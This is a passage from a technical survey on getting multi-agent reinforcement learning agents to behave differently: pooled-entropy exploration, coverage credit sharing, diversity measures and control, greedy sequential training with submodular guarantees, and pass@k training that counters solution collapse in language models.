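De Paola and colleagues tested PGPSE in two grid worlds, a maze and a pair of rooms joined by a corridor, each with 43 reachable positions. A run in the rooms lasted eight steps, so no agent could visit more than nine positions. They compared the agents with a single policy trained on the pooled entropy of its own two, four or six runs, which isolates the benefit of letting the agents differ. The separate agents reached higher entropy and visited more positions in both worlds, with and without random errors in movement. Each additional agent helped less, probably because the worlds are so small.

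The separate agents also produced more useful data for training a new agent. The researchers took one run from each agent, chose a goal position, and trained a new agent on the recorded data alone. The new agent learned to reach far more of the possible goals with data from the separate agents than with data from the single policy.

### Fifty policies and a thousand robots

A robot with continuous joint angles never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits no longer works. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) estimates the entropy from distances instead. For each visited state, it measures the distance to a near neighbour among the states that any agent visited, then sums the logarithms of these distances. Crowded states have close neighbours and contribute little, so an agent gains by going where the others have not been. To save memory, all the policies share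 the first layers of one network, but each has its own small output layer.

The tests used 1,000 simulated four-legged robots controlled by 1, 10 or 50 policies. Where the robots could move freely, the single policy reached the highest entropy, ten policies came close, and fifty learned more slowly. On stepped pyramids and uneven caves, the fifty policies did better and needed fewer samples. The number of runs was fixed, so each of the fifty policies learned from only 20 runs per update, while the single policy learned from all 1,000. On easy ground, the benefit of specialising did not make up for this loss of data.

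The researchers also used the policies as starting points for a task that gives reward only for reaching a goal. They picked whichever of the fifty did best on this task and continued training it. This policy learned faster at first than the single exploratory policy, though both ended at about the same level, above a policy that started from random weights. As with best-of-$N$, a varied collection helps here because one of the fifty policies is likely to be heading towards the goal already.

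### Dividing a bonus by lost coverage

Pooled entropy gives every agent the same score, so an agent that repeats its neighbour's route receives as much as one that explores somewhere new. In *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep that shared score and add a second reward for states that are rarely visited or hard to predict, which they divide among the agents according to what each contributed.

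Let $C_i$ be the set of states that agent $i$ has visited so far in the current run. Its contribution is

$$\ell_i = \Big|\bigcup_j C_j\Big| - \Big|\bigcup_{j\ne i} C_j\Big|,$$

the number of states that the team would lose without it. This is a difference reward for coverage. A smaller term favours states that few agents have visited. CoverShare smooths these credits over time, turns them into shares with a softmax, and rescales the result so that the total bonus stays the same. Suppose three routes cover states {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2}. The first two each have one state to themselves and the third has none. Without the smoothing and the smaller term, and if the three bonuses started out equal, the routes would receive about 45%, 45% and 9% of the total.

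Because the total bonus is fixed, one agent's gain is another's loss. An agent's share also depends on its own actions, so the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not apply. Each agent follows the gradient of the shared entropy plus a term that rewards it for taking a larger share of the bonus.

The main test simulated an orchard with 154 road positions, from which an inspector could see 107 sections of tree rows. Six routes started at one entrance, and training used routes of 40 actions. The table gives the expected number of sections seen from at least one route, averaged over eight training runs.

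| Method | 40 actions | 80 actions | 120 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy only | 0.22 | 3.18 | 8.32 |
| Pooled entropy and bonus, no credit shares | 0.43 | 4.99 | 11.87 |
| CoverShare, six policies | 17.84 | 22.52 | 28.38 |
| CoverShare, one of the six policies run six times | 8.28 | 17.12 | 24.96 |

Agents trained on entropy alone barely got past the entrance in 40 actions. The six identical agents in the last row see 8.28 sections, so a little under half of CoverShare's improvement over pooled entropy would remain if every agent copied one trained policy. That part comes from routes that reach further, and the rest comes from routes that differ. With 120 actions, the six distinct policies are only 3.42 sections ahead, because an agent with more time covers more ground by itself.

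Gains elsewhere were smaller. On seven public test tasks, the number of states visited rose by 16% on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing to about 50%. In a world of rooms joined by narrow passages, it rose from 12.75 to 14.04. Cao and colleagues also showed that it matters which agent receives the credit. In that world, the method without credit shares visited 12.86 states, giving each agent's share to a different agent resulted in 12.66, and using the lost-coverage term alone resulted in 13.83. CoverShare deliberately doesn't apply the shares to the entropy score itself, but doing so worked much better than the published method, reaching 18.16 states. This suggests that dividing the entropy score equally was limiting how many states the agents visited.

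### Paying agents to be recognisable

In a shared world, agents also affect one another's rewards, and a task reward is usually already in place. A common approach adds a bonus for being recognisable. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe several versions. One, which Chenghao Li and colleagues published in 2021, rewards the *mutual information* between an agent's identity and its trajectory, meaning how much an observer who sees the trajectory learns about which agent produced it:

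$$I(i;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(i\mid\tau)}{P(i)}\right].$$

In the two-site search, a trajectory is one choice of site. If one agent always goes to A and the other to B, the choice identifies the agent and the bonus is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If both choose with the same probabilities, the bonus is zero. When computed over states instead of trajectories, the bonus is the divergence part of pooled entropy, so pooled entropy is an identity bonus plus a reward for how widely each agent spreads over states on its own.

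The two parts help in different situations. Near the saddle point at $p=q=0.6$, an identity bonus with weight 0.1 makes a small difference between the agents double in about 10 units of time instead of 12. But its gradient is zero when the agents are exactly equal, so the first difference still has to come from random sampling. The identity bonus also does little for two agents that have both learned to search A 99% of the time, since they are nearly indistinguishable. Pooled entropy pushes such agents towards B. At the same weight, it adds a slope of $-0.23$ in each agent's probability of searching A to the $-0.39$ from the team return.

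An identity bonus can also reward differences that don't help the team. Suppose both searchers go to A, but agent 1 always walks on the left side of the road and agent 2 on the right. Their trajectories identify them perfectly, so they receive the full bonus of 0.69, but the team still finds the prize only 60% of the time. Longer trajectories allow more such differences, and a learner may well find one before it finds a useful division of labour.

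The bonus works against the task when agents should act alike. Two agents that meet at the park earn 2 and no bonus. Two agents that go to different places earn nothing from the task and 0.69 times the bonus weight, so above a weight of about 2.9 they earn more by going to different places. Bettini and colleagues argue that such bonuses can change which policy is optimal and may need extensive retuning for every new task. A designer could reduce the weight to zero during training, but would still have to guess how different the agents need to be for the task.

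### Measuring and fixing the amount of difference

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure difference directly. They give two agents the same observation and compute the distance between their action distributions, then average over observations and over all pairs of agents:

$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big).$$

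Here $O$ is a set of observations from recent runs, and $W_2$, the *Wasserstein distance*, measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussian action distributions with independent components, it is $\sqrt{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|\sigma_i-\sigma_j\|^2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. If one agent always pushes with force $+1$ and another with $-1$, the distance is 2.

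If all agents are equally far apart, the measure stays the same when another joins at that distance and falls when a new agent duplicates an existing role. If $n$ agents form $c$ equal-sized groups of identical agents, with distance $x$ between any two groups, the measure is $x\,n(c-1)/\big(c(n-1)\big)$. With two groups at distance 2, it is 2 for two agents, 1.33 for four and 1.14 for eight.

Agents that score zero may still do different work, because the measure compares them on the same observation, and agents that share one policy may receive different observations.

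The measure can nonetheless detect differences between agents that don't affect their reward. In one experiment, two flying agents learned to shelter from the wind by flying one behind the other, which required them to behave differently from each other. After the wind stopped, they earned the same reward as a pair with one shared policy, but their diversity stayed higher than it had been before the wind. When the wind returned, they sheltered again at once.

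The 2024 paper by Bettini and colleagues uses this measure to set diversity instead of paying for it. In their method, Diversity Control or DiCo, each agent's policy is a shared part plus an individual deviation, which the method rescales:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{target}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\;\pi_{h,i}(o),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. Suppose two agents' deviations are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, a distance of 0.2, and the target is 1. The method multiplies both by five, and the distance becomes 1. The shared part cancels when two agents are compared. The agents still choose where to differ, because the target fixes only the average over observations. When two agents had to reach different goals, they differed most in the area between the goals, where they needed to move in opposite directions.

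The constraint adds no bonus to the reward, but it rules out some policies, possibly including the best one. The two small games show a case where the best policy is ruled out and a case where it isn't. In both, $\delta$ is the fixed gap between the agents' probabilities of choosing the first place.

| Fixed gap $\delta$ | Best return in the two-site search | Best return in the meeting game |
|---|---|---|
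| 0 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The experiments also show that the effect depends on the diversity target. When four agents had to collect four pieces of food, identical agents moved as a group from one piece to the next. Agents with unconstrained policies did better, but two of them sometimes still chased the same piece at the end of training. With a high diversity target, the team learned the optimal policy, and learned it sooner. In a chasing game, two unconstrained pursuers settled at a diversity of 0.3 and both just ran after the evader. Forcing a diversity of 0.6 nearly doubled their reward, and they began to cut off escape routes. The unconstrained agents could have learned this too, so the constraint must have helped by keeping the pursuers out of a poor solution.

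Setting the diversity target too high lowers the team's reward. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok put four rowers in a boat, two on each side, who had to steer without knowing which side they were on. The best rowers on opposite sides always push in opposite directions, so the formula gives an ideal diversity of 1.33. Teams with that target got the highest reward, and teams with targets of 0.5 and 2 got less. For most tasks nobody can calculate the ideal value beforehand, but for simple rewards the curvature test can indicate whether it should be above zero.

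Patel and Jerath therefore adjust the target during training. Their method, ADiCo, makes the target swing slightly up and down. If the team's average return tends to rise when the target is high and fall when it is low, ADiCo raises the target. If the opposite happens, it lowers the target. With three agents that had to reach three different goals, diversity settled at 1.2 to 1.3. With two goals it settled near 0.8, and with one goal near zero. In the three-goal task, diversity settled at the same level whether the target started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

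ADiCo matched the reward of the best of nine fixed diversity targets, which takes nine full training runs to find by trial. In a task where three agents balance an object on a platform, ADiCo kept diversity low, while the unconstrained agents' behavior grew more different and, with the heaviest object, their performance collapsed. Returns also change as the agents learn, and ADiCo cannot fully separate this from the effect of the target. It can also settle on a target that is only locally best, and it sets one diversity level for the whole team.

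### When difference costs more than it brings

Making agents different has another drawback if they learn from one another's data. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) studies robots trained in 24,576 simulated copies of a world. The aim is to produce one *leader* policy, and five *follower* policies explore for it. When the leader learns from a follower's action $a$ in state $s$, it weights the action by $w = \pi_L(a\mid s)/\pi_F(a\mid s)$, the ratio of the probabilities that the leader and the follower give that action. This correction is called importance sampling.

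If the policies differ a lot, a few samples get very large weights and the rest hardly count. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how many equally weighted samples the data are equivalent to. Suppose the leader searches A 90% of the time. If the follower searches A 80% of the time, the effective sample size of its data is about 94% of the actual number of samples. If the follower searches A only 10% of the time, it drops to about 12%.

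An earlier method, SAPG, rewards randomness in every policy and doesn't limit how far the followers drift from the leader. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, its effective sample size was 2% of the data. Shitanda and colleagues keep each follower close to the leader, which raised the effective sample size to between 76% and 94%, depending on how close they kept it. The table gives average final scores on four tasks.

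| Task | One policy | Separate populations | SAPG | Followers held near the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning an object in one hand | 10,661 | 10,294 | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Reorienting an object with arm and hand | 1.0 | 2.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| The same with two arms | 1.4 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Throwing | 15.7 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 |

These results are evidence against both unlimited difference and no difference between policies. The single policy nearly always did far worse than the ensembles. The effective sample size would also be highest if every follower copied the leader, so maximizing it cannot be the only goal. Shitanda and colleagues give followers an identity bonus. A second network predicts which policy produced each action, and a follower gets a larger reward when the prediction is correct. The limit on distance keeps this bonus from pushing followers too far from the leader.

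A more basic objection is that pure exploration may not need different agents. For any group of policies exploring separate copies of any world, one random policy can pick each action, in each state at each time step, as often as the group as a whole does there. By induction over the time steps, this policy visits every state as often as the group does on average. Its pooled entropy over very many runs is therefore as high as the group's, if the policy can depend on the time step and its network can represent the required action probabilities.

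A single random policy shared by all the agents is less reliable over a few runs. In the world with two rooms, two coin-tossing agents with one visit each reach half of the maximum entropy on average, but with ten visits each they reach about 96%. This fits the experiments. With 1,000 runs per update on open ground, K-Myriad's single policy was the best choice. With six short routes through the orchard, one policy run six times saw less than half as much as six distinct policies, and longer routes closed most of the gap. On the pyramids and in the caves, the single policy fell behind despite plenty of runs, probably because one all-purpose policy was hard to learn there.

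The argument does not apply to a team that must succeed within each episode. In the XOR game, two agents that share a policy and each flip a fair coin choose each action as often as two specialists do, but the team still fails half the time, however many episodes it plays.

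## Training agents one after another on what is left to do

A designer can also get agents to divide the work without rewarding them for being different, by training them one at a time. The designer first trains agent 1 alone and then freezes its policy. Agent 2 is then rewarded only for what it adds to agent 1's result, agent 3 only for what it adds to the first two agents' result, and so on.

In the two-site search, agent 1 on its own earns 0.6 at A and 0.4 at B, so it learns to search A. Agent 2 then earns 0 at A, where agent 1 already finds any prize, and 0.4 at B, so it learns to search B, and the team's return is 1.0. No saddle point delays the agents, because the order of training already makes them different. If agent 2 starts out choosing each site half the time, the exact gradient brings it to choosing B 90% of the time in about 33 units of time (learning rate times updates). Agent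 2 does have to start fresh, because a copy of agent 1's network that chooses A 99% of the time needs about 240 units just to fall to 90% at A.

If $f$ is the team return and $s_i$ is agent $i$'s contribution, agent $i$ learns from

$$f(\{s_1,\dots,s_i\}) - f(\{s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}\}).$$

Unlike difference rewards, these gains always add up to the team return. When both searchers find the prize at A, the first searcher's gain is 1 and the second's is 0. The trainer does not have to compute the gains, because the frozen agents' expected return is a constant. Agent $i$ can learn from the return of a team of the first $i$ agents, and the average gradient is the same.

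### Why the greedy order earns at least half the optimum

This procedure is *greedy*, because each agent takes the best option at its turn and ignores the agents still to come. Agent 1 therefore learns a solo-optimal policy, which may not belong to any team-optimal joint policy. Suppose two drones can each watch any two neighbouring sites in a row of four, where the outer sites are worth 1 each and the inner sites 1.05 each. Agent 1 takes the inner pair for 2.1. Agent 2 can then add only 1, so the team earns 3.1. It would earn 4.1 with one drone on the left pair and the other on the right.

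With diminishing returns across agents, the team never loses more than half. Let $g$ be the greedy team's contributions, $g_{<i}$ those of the agents trained before agent $i$, and $o$ a team optimum. If the return is monotone and submodular, then

$$\begin{aligned}
f(o) &\le f(g\cup o)\\
&\le f(g)+\sum_i\big[f(g_{<i}\cup o_i)-f(g_{<i})\big]\\
&\le f(g)+\sum_i\big[f(g_{<i}\cup g_i)-f(g_{<i})\big]\\
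&= 2f(g).
\end{aligned}$$

The first two steps work as in the earlier proof for equilibria, except that $o_i$ now joins only the agents trained before agent $i$. It adds at least as much to them as it would to the whole greedy team. The third step holds because agent $i$ could have chosen $o_i$ at its turn, so its own choice added at least as much as $o_i$ would have. The gains from the agents' own choices, added in training order, sum to $f(g)$.

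This bound dates from 1978. A better bound holds when all the agents have the same options, as in the row of sites. Each new agent then closes at least $1/N$ of the remaining gap to the optimum, so the greedy team earns at least $1-(1-1/N)^N$ of the optimum. This guarantee is 75% for two agents, just below the 76% in the example, and it falls towards $1-1/e$, or 63%, as the team grows. According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63%.

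When the agents' options differ, the result can depend on which agent trains first. In the earlier trap, agent 1 chooses between A (worth 1) and B (0.9), and agent 2 between A and a site worth 0.1. If agent 1 trains first, it takes A, which leaves agent 2 the 0.1 site, and the team earns 1.1. If agent 2 trains first, it takes A, agent 1 takes B, and the team earns 1.9, the most possible. Kumar and Zilberstein (2009) point out in *Event-Detecting Multi-Agent MDPs* that, for a similar greedy planner, the guarantee holds in any order, though a good order may give a better solution.

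Robotics researchers used the scheme before it reached reinforcement learning. *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots* (Singh, Krause, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) coordinates the paths of robots that monitor water quality on limited battery power. It shows how to extend any single-robot planner to a team while roughly keeping the planner's guarantee. If each agent's training reaches only a fraction $q$ of the best available gain, the bound in the third step of the proof gains a factor of $1/q$, and the team still gets at least $q/(1+q)$ of the optimum. For $q = 0.9$, that is 47%.

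### Agents whose movements are uncertain

When chance affects movement, the same policy can produce different trajectories in different episodes, so each agent has to choose a policy instead of a single trajectory. *Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards* (Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar, 2017) proves that the one-half guarantee still holds if the agents have separate dynamics, meaning that an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. The paper also shows that if the reward at each step is monotone and submodular, so is the expected return as a function of the set of policies.

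They also found a way to check how close a finished team is to optimal. For each agent, the trainer calculates how much one extra copy with the best possible policy would add. The team's return plus all these additions is an upper limit on the optimum. In the two-site search, an extra agent would add nothing, so the greedy team is optimal. For simulated patrols of a rail network by 10 to 60 agents, the check showed that some greedy teams earned at least 90% of the optimum. On sensor networks, it guaranteed only 57% to 76%.

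In March 2026, Chen and colleagues, whose drones earn a point for each distinct object in view, proved the guarantee against a stronger standard. Their greedy agents act only on their own states, yet they earn at least half as much as the best team whose members see everyone's state and coordinate their actions. The algorithm handles the agents in turn:

1. For every state, action and time step, the trainer estimates how much agent $i$ would add to the frozen agents' reward, averaging over where those agents might be.
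2. Agent $i$ now has an ordinary single-agent problem with these gains as its reward. The trainer solves it exactly, working backwards from the last step.
3. The trainer freezes agent $i$ and samples many of its trajectories to estimate the gains for agent $i+1$.

The gains are estimated by sampling because an exact average would run over every combination of the frozen agents' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With $K$ agents, $H$ steps, and gain estimates accurate to $\epsilon$, sampling adds a loss of at most $\epsilon KH$ on top of the factor of one half. For ten agents with 100 states, five actions and 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 84,000 sampled trajectories per agent (at 99% confidence). The added loss is then at most 2, out of a return that cannot exceed 20.

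The proof places the greedy team and an independent copy of the optimal team in the same world and follows the four lines above. Unlike a greedy agent, an optimal agent may react to its teammates. But what the optimal agent would add to the frozen agents depends only on how often it takes each action in each state at each time. With separate dynamics, a policy that uses only the agent's own state can reproduce those frequencies, so the greedy agent could have chosen an equally good policy.

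Chen and colleagues' second algorithm is for the case where the trainer does not know the dynamics. It adds a bonus for actions that an agent has rarely tried. Over $T$ episodes, its total shortfall from half the optimum grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. The main text has no experiments with either algorithm.

### When value also fades over time

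In that model the reward at one step does not depend on earlier steps, so a drone that hovers over a busy road collects the road's full value at every step. Zolfimoselo and colleagues removed this restriction in November 2026 in their model of traffic-monitoring drones, where a road loses its value at each visit and then regains it at a rate $\beta$.

The value a visit adds now depends on both the visit before it and the visit after it. A visit $\ell_1$ steps after the previous one and $\ell_2$ steps before the next adds a fraction $(1-e^{-\beta\ell_1})(1-e^{-\beta\ell_2})$ of the road's value. The second factor appears because the visit restarts the road's recovery, which lowers the value of the next visit. With $\beta=0.5$ and two steps on either side, the visit adds only 40%.

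The best route may therefore depend on everything the drones have visited so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. To keep the problem manageable, each drone remembers only its last $m$ positions. The *pre-window curvature* $c_m$ measures the most this can distort: it is the largest fraction of a visit's gain that visits more than $m$ steps earlier can remove. For the traffic reward,

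$$c_m = e^{-\beta(m+1)},$$

since a forgotten visit is at least $m+1$ steps old, and by then the road has regained a fraction $1-e^{-\beta(m+1)}$ of its value. Total curvature would be useless here. It equals 1, because four drones placed around a fifth can watch all of its roads at once and make it redundant. Pre-window curvature counts only the effect of old visits, so it stays below 1.

Greedy Windowed Policy Optimization (GWPO) trains the drones one at a time, freezing each before training the next. Drone $i$'s reward for a visit is what that visit adds to the frozen drones' complete trajectories and drone $i$'s own last $m$ positions. The frozen trajectories include future visits, so drone $i$ can learn to avoid a road that a frozen drone will reach two steps later. The trainer averages over sampled trajectories and solves drone $i$'s problem exactly, with its current position and last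 $m$ positions as the state.

Apart from sampling error, the team earns at least

$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the optimum. The rewards in training ignore each drone's own older visits, so they overstate the true return, but by a factor of at most $1/(1-c_m)$. This has the same effect on the proof as imperfect training with $q=1-c_m$, and $q/(1+q)$ gives the formula. With a recovery rate of 0.5 and a three-step memory, $c_3=e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and the guaranteed share is $0.865/1.865\approx0.46$.

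| Memory $m$ | $c_m$ at $\beta=0.5$ | Guaranteed share | Most histories a drone can have on a 20-by-20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.28 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.39 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.46 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.49 | 1,250,000 |

The last column assumes that a drone can hover or move to one of four neighbouring junctions at each step. Extending the memory beyond three steps improves the guarantee only a little and makes the computation much larger.

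### Greedy training against policy gradient

Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested GWPO on a 20-by-20 road grid with two congested areas, over 20 steps. Memory raised the return compared with the greedy method of Chen and colleagues, and it helped more when roads recovered slowly. When roads recovered immediately, the two methods did about equally well.

The other baseline, SUBPO, trains all the drones at once by policy gradient on the team return. It has two versions, one with a memory of past positions. The table shows returns for a recovery rate of 0.4, using the better version of SUBPO in each case.

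| Drones | GWPO, three-step memory | SUBPO, same computing time | SUBPO, 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 1.031 | 1.025 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.443 | 1.329 | 1.478 |
| 20 | 1.808 | 1.632 | 1.826 |
| 30 | 2.445 | 2.178 | 2.321 |

For small teams, the policy gradient method SUBPO, given enough time, found joint policies up to 6% better than those from GWPO's greedy training. Some of that advantage may come from better information, because SUBPO's drones see one another's positions during flight, while GWPO's drones know only their own. For 30 drones, GWPO did better at every time limit, even though it ran on a single processor core and SUBPO used a graphics processor.

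The formal guarantee is almost uninformative for these runs. To save time, the researchers used about 170 sampled trajectories for 20 drones, which makes the theorem's allowance for sampling error about 3.0, well above the drones' return of 1.8. In practice the sampling error hardly mattered, since using a thousand times as many samples left the return at about 1.80.

### What the guarantees need

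All these proofs assume that the agents do not affect one another's movements. If they do, adding the optimal team to the greedy team disturbs the greedy team, and the frozen agents' trajectories change when a new agent arrives. Greedy training can then fail completely. In the earlier example, agent 2 can collect a reward only if agent 1 opens a door. If agent 1 trains first, it earns nothing for opening the door, so it does not learn to open it, and agent 2 cannot collect the reward later. An extra agent can also lower the team's return, for instance by blocking a corridor, so the return is no longer monotone.

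The trainer must also be able to calculate the exact reward for any subset of the visits, such as what the first three drones would have earned without the fourth. This is easy in a simulator with a known reward formula. GWPO also assumes known dynamics. A trainer that doesn't know the dynamics can still train each agent by policy gradient while keeping the earlier agents frozen, but the guarantee then depends on how close each agent gets to its best possible gain.

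GWPO's guarantee also disappears if value never recovers. In a search or mapping task, each place counts only once, so $c_m=1$ for any memory shorter than the episode and the guaranteed share is zero, though the method may still work well.

Like any team with fixed assignments, a greedy team needs all its members. If agent 1 breaks down in the two-site search, agent 2 still goes to B and finds the prize only 40% of the time. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains all the agents together on their marginal gains, as SubMAPG does, and includes a procedure for agents that join or leave.

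### Tasks that need two agents at once

Greedy training goes wrong when a job needs two agents together. Suppose two movers can each carry a chair worth 1, or together carry a piano worth 10. Agent 1 trains alone and cannot move the piano, so it learns to take a chair. Agent 2 then trains with agent 1 frozen, so it cannot move the piano either and also takes a chair. The team earns 2 instead of 10, and the gap widens as the piano becomes more valuable. The second step of the proof fails here because lifting the piano adds 10 only when both agents do it.

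When agent 1 trains alone in the meeting game, it has no reason to prefer the park. If it happens to settle on the station, agent 2 follows it there and the team earns 1 instead of 2.

Weaker guarantees exist for rewards that are only nearly submodular. The *submodularity ratio* $\gamma$ is the worst-case ratio of what the members of a group add separately to what they add together. It is 1 for a submodular reward and 0 for the piano. Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez (2018), in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications*, prove that greedy choice by $N$ agents achieves at least $0.4\gamma^2/(\sqrt{\gamma N}+1)$ of the optimal reward. For ten agents and $\gamma=0.5$, that is 3%. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* describes a randomised greedy algorithm that guarantees $(1+1/\gamma)^{-2}$, or 11% for the same $\gamma$.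 Both guarantees are zero for the piano.

One remedy is to make greedy choices about jobs instead of agents. Kumar and Zilberstein plan for weather radars that can measure a storm only if several of them scan it together. In each situation, their algorithm picks a set of storms and works out which radars should scan each one. A scan by one radar has no value, but measuring more storms has diminishing returns, so the one-half guarantee holds again. The computation grows exponentially with the number of radars that interact closely, so the method suits networks where each radar has few neighbours.

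Imaginary partners can also help. *D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) computes an agent's credit with extra agents added to the scene, and Tumer, Bejarano and colleagues extended this by placing the extra agents at different locations. In the piano example, an agent with one imaginary helper earns 10 for lifting, so it learns to lift. If the trainer then freezes its policy, the next agent has a real partner and also learns to lift. But if no second agent can reach the piano, the first gives up its chair and gets nothing in return.

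A trainer can also start with jobs that one agent can do and gradually raise the number of agents each job requires. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, did this with simulated rovers and also varied the size of the area they explored. The gradual schedule improved final performance on every task, and on most tasks the rovers learned nothing without it.

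## Teams of language-model agents

A developer can run as many copies of a language model as the budget allows, and on many tasks only one has to succeed. Copies given the same prompt are like two searchers that share one policy.

The two-site search describes this case directly if the sites stand for two ways of solving a problem. Suppose method A works on 60% of the problems in a collection, method B works on the other 40%, and the wording of a problem does not reveal which method it needs. If the model tries A with probability $a$, a single attempt succeeds with probability $0.4+0.2a$. Training that rewards each answer by itself therefore pushes $a$ to 1. The model then solves 60% of the problems, whether it makes one attempt or a hundred. At $a=0.6$, the best shared random policy for two runs, it would solve 76% in two attempts. With four attempts, the best value of $a$ is 0.53, and the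 model would solve 94%.

### How training narrows the range of solutions

Developers often train models with an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong. In a common algorithm, GRPO, the trainer samples a group of answers to one question and reinforces each answer according to how far its score is above the group's average. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how such training affects the variety of answers. Its benchmark, ModeBench, contains five kinds of task, such as colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing a Python function, and each task has several correct solutions. The checker identifies which solution the model found as well as whether it is correct, so a reworded copy does not count as a new solution.

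The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on each kind of task with GRPO and two related algorithms, then estimated the probability that two correct answers to the same question were different solutions. This probability fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. It fell most in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

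The feedback that Lattimore found in a single learner explains this narrowing. One solution's small early lead grows, even though the checker gives every correct solution the same reward. Once a solution is rare, its average gradient is close to zero, so the narrowing is hard to reverse.

Large commercial models also give a narrow range of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 colourings were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions each, 512 attempts found between one and four of them. These tests covered only the finished model, so we cannot tell from them how much of the narrowness came from reinforcement learning.

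A narrow range of solutions does no harm as long as the model's usual solution works. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested what happens when it stops working. They took eight answers from each trained model, removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked the answers again. Models that had kept more solutions were more likely to have an answer that was still valid.

Those models had learned with *replay*. The trainer stores one verified example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on all the stored examples with equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much training as one found a hundred times. Replay cannot preserve a solution that the model never finds. On a smaller model, replay raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 90% compared with training without it, and nearly doubled the effective number of distinct solutions.

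### Training for several attempts

A developer who plans to sample $k$ answers can train the model on pass@$k$ directly. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient for that problem is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) points out that this is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. The weight is $k$ times the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, so an attempt counts for less when the others are likely to succeed. For $k=4$, the weight is 2.9 when each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.1$ and 0.004 when $p=0.9$. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

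Within a single problem, the gradients of both objectives push $p$ upwards, and once the model always succeeds with one method, neither objective favours keeping a second. Pass@$k$ can preserve variety only when different problems need different methods and compete for the same network.

Suppose the model tries A with probability $a=0.9$, so that $p=0.9$ on problems that need A and $p=0.1$ on problems that need B. Under ordinary training, the slope in $a$ is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, which moves the model further towards A. With four attempts, the slope is $0.6\times0.004-0.4\times2.9\approx-1.16$, which moves the model back towards B until $a$ reaches 0.53.

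The trainer does not know $p$ and has to estimate the gradient from a batch of answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this by averaging over every possible group of $k$ answers in the batch. In the version used in the paper's main experiments, an answer's credit is the group's score minus what the group would have scored without that answer. A correct answer earns credit only in groups where all the others are wrong, and a wrong answer earns none. This is a difference reward, with answers in place of agents.

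They trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on mathematics problems, programming tasks and an easy subset of the ARC visual puzzles, sampling 16 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved.

| Test | Trained for one attempt: solved in 1 | solved in 16 | Trained for eight attempts: solved in 1 | solved in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
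| Programming | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| ARC puzzles | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

On mathematics and programming, the model lost a little accuracy on single attempts and gained much more over 16 attempts. Walder and Karkhanis also trained for eight attempts at first, then switched to one attempt after 1,500 steps. This still improved accuracy over several attempts, without lowering single-attempt accuracy. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for eight attempts improved both measures.

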